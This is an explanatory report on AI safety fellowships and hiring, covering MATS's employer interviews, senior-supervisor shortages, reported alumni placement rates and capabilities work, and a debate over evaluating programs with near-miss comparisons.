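In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS chose them from AI companies, think tanks, nonprofits, for-profit safety companies, funders and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical work, so the findings on governance come from fewer interviews. MATS calls the results a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many interviewees held each view.

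The main problem they described was a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so an organisation with money to hire may still be unable to take on beginners. Employers therefore look for people who can work independently from the start. A bad hire would waste their few supervisors' time, so they rely heavily on having worked with a candidate or on a reference from a researcher they trust.

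This partly explains why fellowships can help someone get a job even if they teach little, since a mentor watches the fellow work for months. Some employers thought three months was too short to tell whether someone could work without close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials purely for hiring, which would produce less research but let employers assess four or five times as many people.

Some large organisations had enough supervisors but couldn't get approval for more posts. AI companies also prefer their own engineers for jobs that involve putting safety methods into their products. Those jobs require experience with large production systems, which an outside fellow can't easily get.

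The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI systems take over more of it. Experienced engineers got more out of coding agents because they could recognize badly designed code, which juniors often accepted. If this forecast is right, many of today's fellows are training for work that will become scarcer. But most future supervisors will come from today's juniors, so hiring fewer of them could prolong the shortage. MATS published a similar report in 2024, and when a reader asked how well its predictions had held up, Teichman replied that MATS hadn't formally checked.

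Managers at more than ten organisations interviewed for BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also had trouble finding people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. Several of the 38 leaders in the field who contributed to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) recommended BlueDot's courses, MATS and the GovAI, ERA, Pivotal and Talos fellowships as preparation for a job. Employers evidently value the programs, even if they can't hire everyone who completes them.

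Żurek's review covers more kinds of work, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Kind of work | What Żurek found |
|---|---|
| Technical research | Many juniors, but too few senior researchers and research managers |
| AI security | Strong demand and very few training programs |
| Policy | Demand for political experience and for technical knowledge combined with policy skills, but little recent public evidence |
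| Operations and field-building | Often hundreds of applicants per job, almost none of whom meet the requirements |
| Grantmaking | Only 30 to 60 people worldwide, with too little time to assess every promising project |
| Leading and founding organisations | Anecdotes of a shortage, but no systematic data |

Her conclusions about senior researchers support MATS's conclusions less than they seem to, because she relied on MATS's interviews and BlueDot's research. She warns that much of her review depends on Kidd and MATS. Still, MATS has little reason to exaggerate a problem that makes its own graduates harder to place.

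The table suggests that the programs train the most people for the work with the fewest unfilled jobs. Clay made a similar argument in August 2025 in *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers*, after about 30 hours of research. He added that employers tend to fill even non-research jobs with former researchers. Żurek observed that people without a research background have trouble getting into fellowships, so they miss the usual way to gain the knowledge and contacts that non-research jobs require.

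Some of the shortages may come from where employers look. Żurek wrote that outside AI safety there were "close to no pools" of experienced field-builders, apart from people who organise effective altruism groups. When a reader questioned this, she answered that such people exist but are hard to find, because they rarely have "field-building" in their job titles and share no network. Another reader countered that environmental, labour, religious and health movements have tens of thousands of experienced organisers, who have their own networks and are often on LinkedIn. Employers who insist on detailed knowledge of AI safety would have to train many of these organisers, which would again take senior people's time.

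### What happened to alumni

Programs usually report that most of their alumni work in AI safety. According to Żurek, MATS puts the share at 80% for people who took part before 2025, and says 10% founded organisations. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* gives over 80% for Astra's first cohort. The last three rows of the table come from a 2026 audit by Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in the programs. A dash means the number of people behind the figure is missing.

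| Program | Reported outcome | People counted |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 80% work on AI safety | — |
| Nine fellowships (Clay) | About 80% work in AI safety | 647 |
| Astra, first cohort | Over 80% work full-time in AI safety | — |
| LASR Labs | 90% went on to work in AI safety or security | — |
| Talos | 70% of alumni | 83 |
| BlueDot | 25% get "impactful roles" within six months | — |

Clay's figure is the only one in the table from outside the programs, but it is the least precise. He used AI tools and his own judgement to decide who worked in AI safety, without a formal definition, and describes the result as a rough indication. He counted current participants as well as alumni, and found only people who mentioned a fellowship on LinkedIn. His 218 MATS profiles cover only about half of that program's alumni. If he found half of every program's alumni, and 80% of those worked in AI safety,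 the share among all alumni could be from 40% to 90%. The true figure is probably below 80%, because people who leave the field have less reason to keep the fellowship on their profile.

MATS's alumni survey has a similar weakness. Thomas-Walters reports that only 46% of alumni responded, but MATS is one of only two programs in her audit that publish a response rate.

Clay's data also suggest that some fellows need more than one program before they find work. About 11% went on to another fellowship, though he had expected these programs to lead directly to jobs. The share was 7% for MATS (15 of 218) and 20% for ERA (17 of 84). Fellows may have taken a second fellowship because they couldn't get a job, or because they wanted to move from technical work into policy. One commenter thought it reasonable for a career change to take some people six months rather than three.

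### Alumni who work on AI capabilities

Placement figures also leave out the harm that some alumni might do. In the comments on *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* (2025), Michael Dickens cited data showing that 10% of MATS alumni work on capabilities, meaning they help make AI systems more powerful. Another commenter, Holly Elmore, said she wouldn't be surprised if such programs had a negative return, and objected in particular to recruiting people for Anthropic, which hires more than a third of its own fellows.

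Clay estimated that 4.5% of the alumni in his dataset, about 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. His figure leaves out capabilities work at smaller companies, and some of the 30 may do jobs unrelated to capabilities, so it doesn't contradict the 10% at MATS.

How much it matters that some alumni work on capabilities depends on what the alumni would have done without the program. Suppose 80 of 100 alumni work on safety and 10 on capabilities. If none of them would have worked on AI otherwise, each capabilities researcher would have to do eight times as much harm as each safety researcher does good to cancel out the program's benefit. But if 70 would have worked on safety anyway and 5 on capabilities, the program added 10 safety researchers and 5 capabilities researchers, and each capabilities researcher would have to do only twice as much harm as each safety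 researcher does good.

It could also have moved people from capabilities to safety, a gain the 10% would not reflect. Elmore's objection is broader, because someone who thinks safety work at Anthropic mainly helps the company build more powerful systems would count some of the 80 as harmful too.

### The missing comparison groups

Thomas-Walters audited 17 programs, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR, BlueDot, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program. She used AI to find the programs' claims, then checked every figure against the live pages. None of the programs had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial. One gave the full cost of each outcome, and none had decided how to measure its outcomes before a cohort began.

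She searched only for published evidence, so programs may have done more research privately. ARENA, for example, had studied borderline applicants but not published the results. AI Safety Camp was the only program to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full, including its least flattering estimate. Kidd attributed this to the camp's trouble raising money, since better-funded programs had less reason to commission an assessment.

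Thomas-Walters estimates that funders have spent at least $70 million on these programs. She notes that Kairos, which runs SPAR, had just raised $50 million on the basis of what it called a "shallow retrospective" of about 80 people.

After the audit, ML4Good, which wasn't among the 17, published an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a survey response rate, an estimate for people who hadn't replied and the full cost per outcome. ML4Good still had no comparison group but planned to include one for its next cohort.

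Without a comparison group, a program can't tell how much of its alumni's success it caused. MATS has asked alumni what they think would have happened without it. In figures Kidd described as two years old, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS combined these two very different answers. In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks people that motivated would probably have found their way into the field anyway, although they would still have needed to find a mentor.

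### Comparing admitted applicants with near misses

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. The formal version, a regression discontinuity design, assumes that applicants with almost the same score are alike apart from whether they got in, so a sudden difference in their later careers at the cutoff would be an effect of the program.

The study could use past applications. Researchers would take applicants' admissions scores and look up who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Much of this information is public on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so they wouldn't need to rely on a survey. But programs collected the scores for admissions and would need new consent or another legal basis to use them for research.

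It is plausible that narrowly rejected applicants resemble those narrowly admitted. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers, made early on and again later. The average barely changed, but individual ratings moved by well over a point on a ten-point scale. The two who turned out best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". MATS's own analysis also found that its strongest applicants were hard to rank.

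Single cohorts are usually too small for this comparison. With *n* people on each side of the line, and shares *p₁* and *p₂* working in the field later, the usual margin of error is:

- Margin of error = 1.96 × √[(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)) / *n*]

Suppose 60% of applicants who were narrowly admitted and 40% of those narrowly rejected later work in AI safety. With 20 people in each group, the margin of error would be 30 points, so the 20-point difference could easily be chance. A study would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and almost 400 to have the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference. The full regression discontinuity would need more, because it also has to estimate how outcomes change with the score, so Thomas-Walters suggests pooling data from several programs.

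MATS could get further alone than she thought, because it now takes about 120 people per cohort, not the 60 she cited. In summer 2026 it had 63 people on its waiting list. Comparing them with the 63 lowest-ranked people who got offers would reduce the margin of error to about 17 percentage points. The comparison would be rough, because each stream ranks its own applicants and MATS has no single cutoff.

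Some applicants who narrowly miss a place join another program instead. For example, one applicant rejected by MATS went to Astra. Comparing such applicants with MATS fellows would measure how much better MATS is than the next-best program, so a small difference wouldn't mean that fellowships have little effect.

A commenter who has worked with ML4Good argued that a study of people near the cutoff would miss most of the value, because they expect the best three participants in a group of 15 often to have more impact than the other 12 combined. When another commenter raised a similar concern, Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the program. She agreed that a near-miss study can't measure a program's average effect, but said funders could use one to judge whether ten more places would be worth paying for.

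### Kidd's objections

Kidd argued that the audit looked for the wrong effect, because MATS mainly aims to get people into AI safety careers faster, and many of its fellows might have entered the field eventually without it. In MATS's survey, 10% of alumni said the program had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Kidd has elsewhere described the likely alternative to MATS as moving to a research hub on a grant and hoping that a mentor answers emails. Thomas-Walters replied that researchers could easily include speed by comparing how long admitted and rejected applicants take to get their first job.

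He also pointed out that Coefficient Giving had privately reviewed MATS in detail several times, and he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. Those reviews may well have shaped its funding decisions, but outsiders can't check them. Kidd at first doubted that an outside review would necessarily be better, then clarified that he would prefer one by a capable team. He thought such a team would need expertise in AI safety strategy, which is hard to hire for. Other commenters replied that knowing what is good for AI safety and measuring a program's effects are different skills, and that publishing the existing reviews would already help.

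Kidd objected most strongly to randomising admissions, which another commenter had suggested. He believes human-level AI may be only a few years away, so he didn't want to give up a cohort's best candidates for an experiment. MATS's mentors are unpaid volunteers who choose their own fellows, and he feared losing the best mentors if MATS assigned them people they hadn't picked. The results would also arrive late, because the most important outcomes, such as new organisations, take months to appear.

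Thomas-Walters's proposal avoids these objections because it uses admissions decisions that programs have already made. She told Kidd that his urgency was a reason to study past applicants, because MATS wouldn't have to change whom it admitted.

Even a near-miss study would not show whether a program added to the field. If a program admitted 50 of 100 equally good candidates for 50 jobs, and employers then hired only its graduates, the study would find a very large effect on hiring, but the field could have hired 50 equally good researchers without the program. The program would have added to the field only if some jobs would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to weaker candidates.

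Thomas-Walters says programs almost never address this second question, because answering it requires asking employers. 80,000 Hours came closest, reporting that in 15 cases it had helped an organisation hire someone the organisation wasn't otherwise considering. Employers could also report how long vacancies stay open, how often they readvertise them and why searches fail. Thomas-Walters is considering such a study and has asked employers to share their hiring data.
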